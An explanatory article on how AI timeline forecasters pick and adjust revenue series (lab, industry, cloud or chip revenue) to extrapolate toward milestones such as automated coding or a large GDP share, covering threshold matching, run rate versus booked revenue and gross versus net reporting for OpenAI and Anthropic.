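# Choosing the revenue series to extrapolate in AI timeline forecasts

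## How a revenue curve becomes a date

Revenue extrapolation is a method of forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability or economic importance. The forecaster takes AI companies' sales over the past few years, extends their growth, and finds the year when sales reach a level that only very capable AI could generate. The milestone is usually *transformative AI*, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do almost everything.

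Extrapolating revenue is one of several ways to forecast AI timelines. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI milestones, comes with a review of other methods: surveys of experts, intuition informed by arguments, comparisons between AI computing power and the human brain, and trends in AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are standardized tests. Unlike a benchmark score, revenue is money that customers have paid. A developer can tune a model to a test, but customers tend to cancel a product they find useless. By August 2026, customers were paying almost ten billion dollars a month for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI.

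However, there is no single figure for AI revenue. The money passes from the user through several companies to the hardware makers, and each company records its own sales.

### One payment, four series

Suppose that a programmer pays $100 a month for a coding assistant. The company that sells the assistant doesn't train its own model, so it spends $60 of the $100 on model output from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The developer spends $35 of the $60 to rent computers from a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. The cloud company needs $20 of the $35 to recover what it paid for the specialized chips in its data centers, many of them from Nvidia. The amounts are illustrative, but real firms buy from one another in this order, and this chain of suppliers is usually called the *stack*.

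Actual payments are more complicated. A ChatGPT subscriber pays OpenAI directly, with no application company in between. Other customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, so the cloud company receives the money before the developer does. Google trains models, runs a cloud and designs chips, so some of the steps take place inside one firm without any sale. Cloud companies also buy chips outright and earn the price back over several years, so the programmer's $20 goes toward a sale that Nvidia may have recorded long before. These purchases are so large that a few cloud companies can make up much of a chip maker's revenue. The investment firm Sequoia Capital estimated in 2024 that Microsoft alone accounted for roughly 22% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter.

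A *revenue series* is a sequence of dated revenue figures with a fixed rule for whose sales count, and that rule is its *scope*. The programmer's payment yields four candidates:

- The revenue of one laboratory. The payment adds $60 if the assistant runs on that laboratory's model and nothing if it runs on a rival's.
- The summed revenue of the frontier developers, to which the payment adds $60 whichever of them supplies the model.
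- The cloud companies' revenue from AI, to which it adds $35.
- Spending on the whole supply chain, chips included. Here the payment adds $100 if the forecaster counts each dollar once, and $215 if he simply adds up the sales of all four firms.

If the assistant's maker changes supplier, the first series changes but the second does not. If developers start building their own data centers, the third can shrink even though the programmer still pays $100. The series can therefore grow at different rates for years, even though they all describe the same industry.

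### The formula

The calculation needs three numbers: today's revenue, *R*; the *threshold*, *T*, the revenue at which the forecaster considers the milestone reached; and the *growth factor*, *g*, by which revenue multiplies each year. After *t* years, revenue is *R* × *g*^*t*, and the forecaster solves for the *t* at which this equals *T*.

Logarithms solve for it. The logarithm of a number is how many times one must multiply by a fixed base to reach it, so that in base 10 the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the wait in years:

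*t* = ln(*T*/*R*) / ln(*g*)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, though any base gives the same answer because the formula divides one logarithm by another. The numerator is how much revenue still has to grow, and the denominator is how much it grows in one year, both on a log scale. The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but fast-growing firms usually slow down as they get larger.

For example, in December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1x a year. It set the threshold at $100 trillion a year, which is most of the world economy. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach that threshold, which at 4.1x a year takes ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 8.52 / 1.41 = 6.04 years. Six years from December 2025 is the end of 2031, the date the group gives.

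### Errors in the level and errors in the growth factor

A forecaster can be wrong about *R* or about *g*, and the two mistakes behave differently.

If true revenue is *k* times the figure in use, the distance becomes ln(*T*/*R*) − ln(*k*), and the wait shortens by ln(*k*)/ln(*g*). This change doesn't depend on the threshold, so doubling *R* brings the date forward by 0.63 years at 3x annual growth and 0.30 years at 10x, whether the milestone is two years off or twenty. Doubling *T* delays the date by the same amount, since only the ratio of *T* to *R* matters.

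The growth factor is in the denominator, so changing it scales the entire wait. If revenue still has to grow a hundredfold, it would take 4.2 years at 3x annual growth and 2.9 years at 5x. If it has to grow a thousandfold, the difference between the two waits increases from 1.3 years to 2.0.

| Growth factor | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a hundredfold | Years to grow a thousandfold | Years saved by doubling *R* |
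|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 5x | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| 10x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

The thousandfold column is plausible. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, which they describe as around one-thousandth of the world economy. They calculate that revenue growing 3x a year would match the world economy in about six years, though they call this calculation very naive.

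An error in the revenue level has to be large to shift the date as much as confusing 3x annual growth with 5x. The level would have to be wrong by a factor of 4.3 if revenue must grow a hundredfold, and by a factor of 9 if it must grow a thousandfold. Growth estimates, however, easily differ by as much as 3x and 5x. Epoch AI compared Anthropic and OpenAI from the point at which each passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, and found growth of 10x a year for Anthropic and 3.4x for OpenAI. At those rates, a hundredfold increase takes 2.0 and 3.8 years respectively, and a thousandfold increase takes 3.0 and 5.6 years.

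The table also shows that the date is more sensitive to the growth factor when growth is slow. For a hundredfold increase in revenue, a fall in annual growth from 10x to 5x adds less than a year, while a fall from 3x to 2x adds almost two and a half years. A forecaster who is unsure of the growth factor should therefore expect slower growth than estimated to delay the date by more than faster growth would bring it forward.

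The growth factor *g* is usually calculated by dividing a later revenue figure by an earlier one, so overstating both by the same proportion doesn't change *g*, but overstating only the later one does. If a company reports $10 billion one year and $30 billion the next, *g* is 3x and the wait to reach a $3 trillion threshold is 4.2 years. If both figures were 20% too high, *g* is still 3x and the wait is 4.4 years, about two months longer than the reported figures imply. If only the second was 20% too high, revenue really grew from $10 billion to $25 billion, so *g* is 2.5x and the wait is 5.2 years, a full year longer. A scope that is too wide or too narrow therefore has a fairly small effect on the date if it misstates revenue by the same proportion each year, but a much larger one if that proportion drifts.

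### OpenAI or Nvidia?

In the version of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, wrote that he was also interested in extrapolating AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. He called this a decent proxy for the arrival of AGI and reported that it pointed to the early 2030s. He gave it some weight, but less than the AI Futures Project's model. The choice of revenue series came up in the comments on the post.

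One reader thought revenue was better to extrapolate than benchmarks or measures of computing power, because it is harder to game and offers a clearer threshold, with AGI arriving when revenue is about the size of gross domestic product (GDP).

Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland replied that the exercise was useful but much weaker evidence than the model. He began his objections by asking, "Which revenues would you extrapolate?" and pointed out that OpenAI's and Nvidia's give different results.

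Lifland's second objection, which he called the most important, concerned the shape of the curve. The formula amounts to drawing a straight line through the logarithm of revenue, but start-up revenue does not normally follow one. Without the straight line, a forecaster needs another way to predict how growth will change. Lifland thought past start-ups could not provide one, because none of them grew to the size of the world economy and their record would imply that AGI never comes. That leaves the abilities of the AI systems themselves, which the model extrapolates using the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In response to the reader's point about revenue's advantages, Lifland rated the time horizon about as good as revenue or slightly better, and considered both hugely uncertain.

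If the objection about shape is right, the forecast date could be much later. According to You and Bye, a maturing technology company's growth ordinarily slows from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50%, then to 20 or 30%. If revenue spends one year at each of the first three rates and then grows 25% a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost 14 years, compared with 4.2 years at a constant 3x.

How much weight forecasters should give precedent is less clear now than when Lifland wrote. He attached a graph from Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, which covers OpenAI's plan to grow from a little over $10 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. The article found no company that had grown that much that quickly, though the plan requires only about 2.2x growth a year. Anthropic has since grown faster. Its *run rate*, the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year,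 rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to You and Bye. Seven months of growth do not refute the rule that large firms slow down, but forecasters can no longer argue that no large firm has grown this fast.

Another contributor to the thread suggested watching for revenue growth that fails to slow, for instance growth above 2x a year at revenues around $100 billion. Most successful start-ups slow down after a short burst, and most companies do not keep improving their products drastically once the first one sells, so lasting growth of this kind would mean that AI development keeps producing new things worth paying for. On Lifland's first question, the contributor thought the most useful indicators were companies that serve AI to end users, which favors OpenAI over Nvidia. Kokotajlo had already proposed a similar growth test in *AI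 Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in which growth of 4x or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates and growth of 2x or less would be evidence for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached 3.5x by August, on You and Bye's figures, with four months of the year left.

The last comment in the thread is almost certainly Kokotajlo's, since its writer mentions his own "all-things-considered" forecast, and only Kokotajlo and Lifland had published one with the model. He broadly agreed with Lifland but did not think the gap between the two methods was large, and he preferred a weighted mix.

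Nobody in the thread worked out how the choice between OpenAI's and Nvidia's revenue changes the date, and the formula gives no general answer because the effect depends on the threshold. For example, a developer with revenue of $20 billion growing 3x a year would reach $2 trillion in 4.2 years, while a chip maker with $200 billion growing 2x a year would reach it in 3.3. If the threshold were $100 trillion, the developer would get there first, in 7.8 years against 9.0. The two curves cross after 5.7 years, at about $10 trillion, and above that level the developer's faster growth outweighs the chip maker's higher starting revenue. A forecaster therefore has to choose a threshold before working out which series gives the earlier date, and has little reason to suppose that the same threshold suits a developer and a chip maker.

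## Matching the series to the milestone

A forecaster has to decide which event to predict before choosing a threshold. Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 use revenue to predict when at least three different events will happen: the automation of coding inside an AI company, the automation of all work that people can do from home, and AI's growth into a large part of GDP. These events could be years apart, and they involve different buyers and sellers.

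### Coding, remote work and GDP

The coding milestone concerns a single company's best system. The AI Futures Project calls it the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a 2026 update of its forecasts, the group estimates when this milestone will arrive partly by extrapolating the leading model developer's revenue, and leaves out Nvidia's. A developer's revenue depends fairly directly on how good its models are, while a chip maker's also grows when customers buy chips for models they haven't trained yet.

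The group fits revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, rather than directly to calendar time. It finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index currently rises by about 15 points a year. In the model, the index rises more slowly if data-center construction slows, which makes the predicted date later. The date is earlier if AI speeds up AI research. Because the forecasters expect Anthropic's tenfold annual growth to slow soon, their median estimates of the current growth factor are 5x to 7x.

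The weak point in extrapolating revenue is the choice of threshold, because past revenue doesn't show how much a developer will earn when it first automates coding. The forecasters have to guess. They give more weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's median estimate is 20x, compared with 2x today. Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to coding ability, such as when a developer shifts computing power from research to customers. Even so, extrapolating revenue, uplift and the time horizon gave similar dates.

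A comment under *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) proposes a threshold that is easier to calculate, the point at which AI coding revenue exceeds the combined income of all software engineers. This threshold covers the whole profession, so the matching series is every company's revenue from AI coding products. It is a different milestone from a laboratory automating its own programming, which could happen long before banks and hospitals automate theirs.

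Remote work has buyers in every industry, and the milestone does not depend on which company sells the AI. One laboratory's revenue would leave out the work its rivals automate. The most direct series is therefore worldwide end-customer revenue, which counts each final buyer's payment for AI services once. Forecasters usually derive the threshold from wages. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates worldwide pay for remote work at about $20 trillion a year and uses the whole sum as his threshold. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that AI companies might collect only a tenth of the value they create, which would lower the threshold to $2 trillion. If revenue triples each year, it reaches the lower threshold 2.1 years sooner.

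In considering how OpenAI might meet its revenue targets, Epoch AI also assumed that the company would keep a tenth of the value it creates. It supposed that OpenAI's current and near-term products could raise productivity by 10% in remote-compatible work, which it assumed to be about 20% of a $110 trillion world economy. That gain would be worth $2.2 trillion, of which OpenAI would keep $220 billion. Extending the same assumptions to full automation gives $2.2 trillion in revenue, close to Greenblatt's figure. Because both calculations assume a tenth, their agreement is not evidence that this share is right.

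The GDP milestone concerns AI's effect on an economy rather than its capabilities. The most relevant series is spending on AI by all final buyers in the country concerned, including what they pay to foreign developers. AI could reach this milestone largely through wider use of existing models. According to You and Bye, if OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and benchmark scores also rise quickly, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if its abilities stop improving then. A revenue threshold of several hundred billion dollars might therefore help date an economic effect but falsely indicate the automation of remote work.

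### The same-scope rule

The revenue series and the threshold must cover the same companies, products and countries. A mismatch by a factor of *k* shifts the date by ln(*k*)/ln(*g*) years, just as an error of that size in today's revenue does.

Suppose the threshold is $2 trillion for the whole industry. According to an estimate cited by You and Bye, the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, excluding double counting. At 3x annual growth, it would reach $2 trillion in 2.2 years. Anthropic's run rate, $65 billion at the end of July, would take 3.1 years to get there at the same rate. A forecaster who applies the industry threshold to Anthropic therefore gets a date almost eleven months too late.

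To use Anthropic's revenue, a forecaster has to multiply the industry threshold by the company's market share. Anthropic's $65 billion is about 37% of the industry's $175 billion, so its threshold would be about $740 billion, which it would also reach in 2.2 years. If the share changes, the forecaster has to predict what it will be at the time of the milestone. Thomas Larsen expects the leading company to be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. He justifies the upper limit by guessing that the whole industry would then be five to ten times as large.

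Revenue and GDP also need to cover the same countries. The investor Elad Gil, in *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, put OpenAI and Anthropic at 0.1% of US GDP each, dividing rumored run rates of about $30 billion by a GDP of roughly $30 trillion. But both companies sell worldwide. If half their sales are in the US, each company's American revenue is 0.05% of US GDP. Each company's worldwide revenue of $30 billion is less than 0.03% of world GDP.

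If either company's revenue tripled every year, Gil's ratio would reach 20% in 4.8 years. American revenue would take 5.5 years to reach 20% of US GDP, and worldwide revenue would take 6.0 years to reach 20% of world GDP. Gil's mixed ratio therefore reaches 20% at least seven months too early. The two consistent calculations differ by half a year because they date different milestones. On these assumptions, the US buys half the AI but produces just over a quarter of the world's output, so AI becomes a large share of its economy sooner.

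The opposite mistake, comparing American revenue with a world threshold, makes the forecast date too late. If the US accounts for half of world revenue and revenue triples each year, the error is 0.63 years.

### Revenue is not GDP

Even if the scopes match, $6 trillion of AI revenue would not mean that AI had added $6 trillion to GDP. GDP is the sum of every firm's *value added*, which is its sales minus what it pays other firms for inputs used up in production. Walmart, for example, sells about $700 billion of goods a year but has to buy them first. If three quarters of that money goes to suppliers, Walmart's value added is at most $175 billion, and less after it pays for electricity and advertising.

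AI developers buy inputs too. In the earlier coding-assistant example, the developer received $60 and paid $35 of it to a cloud company, so its value added was $25. If the programmer's employer pays for the assistant, the full $100 is an input to the employer's own product. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, explain that standard national accounts treat most AI production this way, as an intermediate good that cancels out when final GDP is calculated. They propose a separate measure, "AI GDP", to make that production visible.

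Walmart also seems to be a counterexample to any revenue threshold of a few hundred billion dollars, since it earns that much without being close to AGI. A common reply is that retail sales mostly move existing spending around. If Walmart's sales doubled next year, it would most likely be because shoppers had left other stores, whereas AI sales may pay for work that nobody would otherwise have done.

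How far this reply succeeds depends on what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Suppose a firm pays contractors $1 million a year to answer customers' questions, then replaces them with an AI service that costs $100,000. If the contractors find other jobs in which they produce $1 million, the economy keeps the customer service and gains their new output, minus the $100,000 in resources used for the AI. GDP rises by $900,000, nine times the AI revenue. If they find no other work, the $100,000 in AI revenue adds nothing to output.

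Korinek and McKelvey think AI's benefit to consumers is probably much larger than its recorded revenue, partly because developers offer many services free. But GDP also leaves out much of this benefit, so AI's effect on GDP may not exceed its revenue by as much.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's 2025 estimate follows the same-scope rule and converts revenue into GDP. His milestone was AI accounting for 20% of US GDP, or about $6 trillion a year. He expected AI companies to earn about $20 billion in 2025 and assigned half to the US, which he thought might be a slight underestimate. Revenue had roughly tripled each year for two and a half years.

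Greenblatt then assumed a multiplier of ten between AI companies' revenue and AI's effect on GDP, because the companies keep only a small part of the value they create. Dividing $6 trillion by ten gives a threshold of $600 billion in US revenue, 60 times the starting figure. At 3x growth a year, revenue would reach that threshold in ln(60)/ln(3) = 3.7 years, which he rounded to four, giving a date in early or mid-2029. Two thirds of that revenue would be added in the final year, so he expected GDP growth of around 10%.

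Greenblatt called the multiplier debatable because AI companies might keep more than a tenth of the value, GDP might record value poorly, and some AI sales might only displace other sales. He suggested 3 or 5 as alternatives and said they would add another year. The table shows the effect, counting from the middle of 2025, with a multiplier of 1 for comparison.

| GDP effect per dollar of revenue | US revenue needed | Increase from $10 billion | Wait at 3x | Date |
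|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $600 billion | 60-fold | 3.7 years | Spring 2029 |
| $5 | $1.2 trillion | 120-fold | 4.4 years | Late 2029 |
| $3 | $2 trillion | 200-fold | 4.8 years | Spring 2030 |
| $1 | $6 trillion | 600-fold | 5.8 years | Spring 2031 |

Existing measurements do little to narrow this range. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the recent improvement in AI's quality had passed into final output, it would have added 4 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2025. That is about $1.2 trillion, more than a hundred times the US revenue in Greenblatt's estimate. They present this as an upper bound and don't claim that mismeasured AI output is large enough yet to change headline GDP figures materially.

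The formula also uses the multiplier at the time of the milestone, which may differ from today's. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by 94% a year, so revenue grows far more slowly than output. They think the decline could slow or even reverse once AI competes mainly with human workers instead of older models. AI companies might then keep more of the value they create, which would lower the multiplier and raise the threshold. But higher prices would also make revenue grow faster, so a forecaster who changes the multiplier for this reason should change the growth factor too.

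Greenblatt also had doubts about the growth factor. He thought revenue growth would probably slow, since progress could stall, investors could provide too little money, or chip factories could run out of capacity around 2029. Past growth might also have come from a few industries with limited demand. But he thought market saturation was less likely to slow AI than other technologies, because AI revenue growth came mostly from improvements in the technology. More useful systems could even speed up growth. He gave roughly a 35% chance that revenue would grow at least exponentially all the way to his threshold before 2030. He did not particularly like the method, and concluded only that it made very large changes within four years look plausible.

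### Revenue since the estimate

If Greenblatt's $20 billion was the worldwide run rate in the middle of 2025, tripling each year would bring it to about $87 billion by the end of October 2026. Anthropic alone had a run rate of about $81 billion on October 31, according to a filing with the US securities regulator reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was near $50 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, though other reports put it higher. Together they come to about $131 billion, about 50% above that projection. If revenue had already reached $20 billion at the start of May 2025, they would be about 25% above it.

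The $175 billion industry estimate would give a much larger lead, since the path reaches only $60 billion by the middle of 2026. But Greenblatt did not list the companies in his $20 billion, and the industry estimate seems to cover far more than model developers. You and Bye note that every dedicated developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic was earning less than $1 billion a year, so most of the rest of the $175 billion must come from companies with other businesses, such as Google, or from firms that build on other companies' models.

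At 3x annual growth, a 50% lead brings the date forward by about four and a half months. Restarting Greenblatt's calculation from $131 billion, still assuming half of it is in the US, moves his date from spring 2029 to November 2028. Using a multiplier of 3 instead of 10 in this new calculation would move the date to December 2029.

Growth may also have slowed already. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $81 billion between the end of July and the end of October, a pace of 2.4x a year. That period includes what Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, calls a "startling one-month surge". Ehsan also reports the filing's warning that growth could slow sharply. Three months is a short period for calculating an annual rate, but if both companies continued at 2.4x, US revenue would reach $600 billion in May 2029, eliminating the lead over Greenblatt's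 path.

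## Putting reported revenue figures on one basis

Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion and OpenAI's of about $50 billion add up to about $131 billion, but the two companies count some of their sales differently. The total is also an annualized pace of sales, and the companies sold far less than that over the previous year. A forecaster who collects revenue figures from the news has to correct for both problems before fitting a curve, and also has to watch for figures that are wrong.

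### Run rate and booked revenue

*Booked revenue* is the revenue a company recorded over a past period, such as the last twelve months. Its run rate is often one month's revenue multiplied by 12. When a company is growing, its run rate is higher than its revenue for the last twelve months because the company earned less in the earlier months than in the latest one.

If growth is steady, the gap depends only on the growth factor. Let *R* be today's run rate. At a point *s* years ago, the company was earning at a pace of *R*/*g*^*s*. Adding up that pace over the past year, which means integrating from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1, gives the revenue booked in the last twelve months:

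booked revenue = *R* × (1 − 1/*g*) / ln(*g*)

The run rate is therefore ln(*g*) / (1 − 1/*g*) times booked revenue. The last column of the table shows how much later the forecast date is if the forecaster mistakenly uses booked revenue instead of the run rate.

| Growth factor | Run rate divided by booked revenue | Delay to the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.39 | 5.7 months |
| 3x | 1.65 | 5.5 months |
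| 5x | 2.01 | 5.2 months |
| 10x | 2.56 | 4.9 months |

These ratios use the pace at the very end of the period. A run rate based on the whole last month is slightly lower, which reduces the ratios to 1.57 at 3x and 2.33 at 10x.

The delay hardly varies because a twelve-month total is close to the pace of sales halfway through those twelve months. Using that total as today's figure is like using a run rate from five or six months ago. For example, the industry estimate of $175 billion for June 2026, which You and Bye take from the research publication Exponential View, is a run rate. At 3x annual growth, the industry would have booked about $106 billion over the previous twelve months. Starting from $106 billion instead of $175 billion would move the forecast date five and a half months later, whatever the threshold.

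A threshold such as a year's GDP or a year's wages is a twelve-month total. AI companies' run rate would pass it about five months before their sales over a full year did. Forecasters can use either event as the milestone if they say which one they mean.

Mixing the two kinds of figure within one series distorts a forecast more, because it changes the growth factor. Suppose revenue triples each year. If the first figure is booked revenue and the next year's is a run rate, revenue seems to grow 4.9x, and the projected time to a hundredfold increase falls from 4.2 years to 2.9. If the order is reversed, revenue seems to grow only 1.8x, and the projected time rises to 7.7 years. The error is smaller in a longer series. If the run rate comes three years after the booked figure instead of one, revenue seems to grow 3.5x a year rather than 4.9x.

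Anthropic's figures show how large the distortion can be. The company booked revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Those figures come from the S-1 it published in October 2026, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Its run rate was $71 billion on September 30, 2026, going by the figures in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A forecaster who compared that run rate with booked revenue for 2025 would find growth of 15.5x in nine months, or 39x a year. Comparing it with the $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025 gives about 16x a year, and comparing twelve-month totals at the same two dates gives about 15x.

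### When growth is not steady

The conversion formula overestimates Anthropic's run rate. The company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). Adding the last quarter of 2025 gives $35.3 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, about 13 times the total for the previous twelve months. At that growth rate, the formula gives a run rate of $98 billion. The actual run rate was lower, at $71 billion, because Anthropic's growth slowed toward the end of the period.

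A forecaster can plot quarterly revenue beside run rates, without assuming steady growth, by multiplying it by four and dating the result to the middle of the quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, then $2.0 billion, $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion in the next three quarters, and $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Quarterly revenue also shows recent changes in growth that twelve-month totals hide. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times that of a year earlier but only 47% higher than in the second quarter, and four quarters of 47% growth come to 4.6x a year. Growth over shorter periods is harder to interpret. Anthropic's run rate grew from $65 billion to $71 billion over August and September, a pace of 1.7x a year, and then to $81 billion in October, a pace of 4.9x. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions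 claims that customers use AI less in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes any such effect but takes longer to show a slowdown.

### Gross and net reporting

Cloud platforms keep a fee when they sell access to a developer's models. A developer using *gross reporting* records the full price as revenue and the fee as an expense, while one using *net reporting* records only the part it receives. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives an example in which a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider and Anthropic can record the full $100. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales.

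US accounting rules allow both. The test is whether the developer is the *principal* in the sale or an agent for someone else. A principal, broadly, controls the service before the customer receives it. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

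A forecaster can convert gross revenue to net using two numbers: *c*, the share of sales that go through cloud platforms, and *m*, the fraction of those sales that the platforms keep. Net revenue is gross revenue multiplied by (1 − *cm*). If a developer's customers spend $100 billion, half of it through clouds that keep 20%, the developer reports $100 billion gross or $90 billion net. At 3x annual growth, the difference moves the forecast date by a little over a month.

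If customers spend $300 billion the next year and neither *c* nor *m* changes, net revenue also triples, to $270 billion, so the accounting method doesn't affect the growth factor. But if the cloud share rises from 50% to 80%, net revenue is only $252 billion and its growth factor is 2.8x. Raising the fee from 20% to 35% while the cloud share stays at 50% has a similar effect, with net revenue of $247.5 billion.

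Anthropic's figures suggest that the fees it pays cloud platforms have recently changed more than the share of its sales made through them. Sales through Amazon and Google made up 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. In 2025 it paid the platforms about $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales, or 16 cents per dollar, according to a Reuters analysis carried by Business Standard. Reporting revenue net of these fees would have lowered the 2025 figure by less than 8%.

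The cloud share was 48% in the first half of 2026, almost the same as before, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. But fees to channel partners, which include the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Cloud sales in that period were about $7.8 billion, so the fees come to roughly 35 cents per dollar of cloud sales, twice the rate for 2025. This is probably an upper estimate, because some of the fees may have gone to other partners and the two calculations may define fees differently. OpenAI's complaint about billions of dollars therefore fits 2026 but not 2025, when fees totaled a few hundred million dollars.

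On these numbers, Anthropic kept about 92% of its gross revenue in 2025 and 83% in the first half of 2026. If a change of that size happened within one year, a company whose gross revenue tripled would see its net revenue grow only 2.7x. At those rates, net revenue would take about five months longer than gross revenue to grow a hundredfold. Extrapolating the slower rate would be a mistake, because platforms cannot take a larger cut every year indefinitely. It is safer to fit the growth factor to gross revenue and then subtract an assumed fee.

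Gross figures also suit a threshold based on what customers pay for AI, while net figures are closer to what the developer has available to spend. But converting OpenAI's revenue to gross requires its partner sales and fees, which OpenAI has not published, and sources disagree about how it counts partner sales. Mills and You and Bye write that OpenAI books its share of them, but according to the Reuters report in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, it leaves out sales through partners such as Amazon and Google altogether.

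Converting Anthropic's revenue to net is easier. If the company still keeps 83% of its gross revenue, its $81 billion becomes about $67 billion, and the two companies' total falls from $131 billion to $117 billion. If revenue triples each year, this delays the forecast date by just over a month. The choice between gross and net matters more for deciding which company is ahead, and by how much, than for dating a distant milestone.

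### Where the figures come from

Revenue figures in news stories can range from audited totals to guesses. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026) sorts the evidence for 68 companies into six grades. From highest to lowest, they are filings with the US securities regulator, dollar figures that executives disclose, statements that mention AI revenue without giving an amount, third parties' claims about recurring revenue, commentary from private companies, and extrapolated estimates. In May 2026, only four companies had figures in the top grade, and none was a frontier developer. Three make chips, and the fourth, CoreWeave, rents out computing power.

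Auditors have to check the annual accounts in an S-1 filing like Anthropic's, though quarterly figures are usually unaudited, and accounting standards don't define a run rate. The filing can also be used to check earlier leaks. Reuters had reported 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion from a confidential copy, and the published figure was $4.585 billion. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, and the amended filing gave $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

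The $65 billion run rate reported for the end of July is also consistent with the quarter's revenue. If July's revenue was a twelfth of $65 billion, September's was a twelfth of $71 billion, and August's was halfway between, the total is $17.0 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic booked.

Reports about OpenAI were less reliable. You and Bye put its run rate at over $40 billion in August 2026. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later she reported that the comparable figure was $50 billion. Her sources said the higher figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

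That explanation requires OpenAI's cloud arrangements to differ greatly from Anthropic's. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16 cents per dollar, a $20 billion gap would imply $125 billion of partner sales, more than the $70 billion total. Even at 35 cents, partner sales would be $57 billion, about four fifths of the total. The gap is more plausible if OpenAI records little or nothing from those sales.

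Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* gives a second account of the error. In this account, OpenAI told investors that revenue had grown by 70%, and the investors applied this to a base of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. If the 70% was measured from a lower base, such as July's revenue, the true figure would be smaller. A 70% rise to $50 billion, for example, would start from about $29 billion.

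OpenAI's quarterly revenue fits the lower figure of $50 billion. It booked $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to KSL, and $10 billion in the third, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. A run rate of $70 billion on OpenAI's own accounting would mean $5.8 billion of revenue in September. That would leave $4.2 billion for July and August together, less per month than in the second quarter. A run rate of $50 billion would mean $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in the two earlier months, which is consistent with steady growth. For example, monthly run rates of $29 billion, $40 billion and $50 billion would produce $9.9 billion for the quarter. This agrees with Business Today's account but doesn't rule out the other one, since a figure restated by Anthropic's method would not appear in OpenAI's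 own books.

The next table shows what each report implies for a forecast. It measures growth from OpenAI's $20 billion run rate at the start of 2026 and uses an illustrative threshold of $2 trillion.

| Reported run rate | Date of the figure | Implied annual growth | Date of reaching $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | Mid-August 2026 | 3.0x | Early 2030 |
| $70 billion | End of September 2026 | 5.3x | October 2028 |
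| $50 billion | End of September 2026 | 3.4x | October 2029 |
| $50 billion | End of November 2026 | 2.7x | August 2030 |

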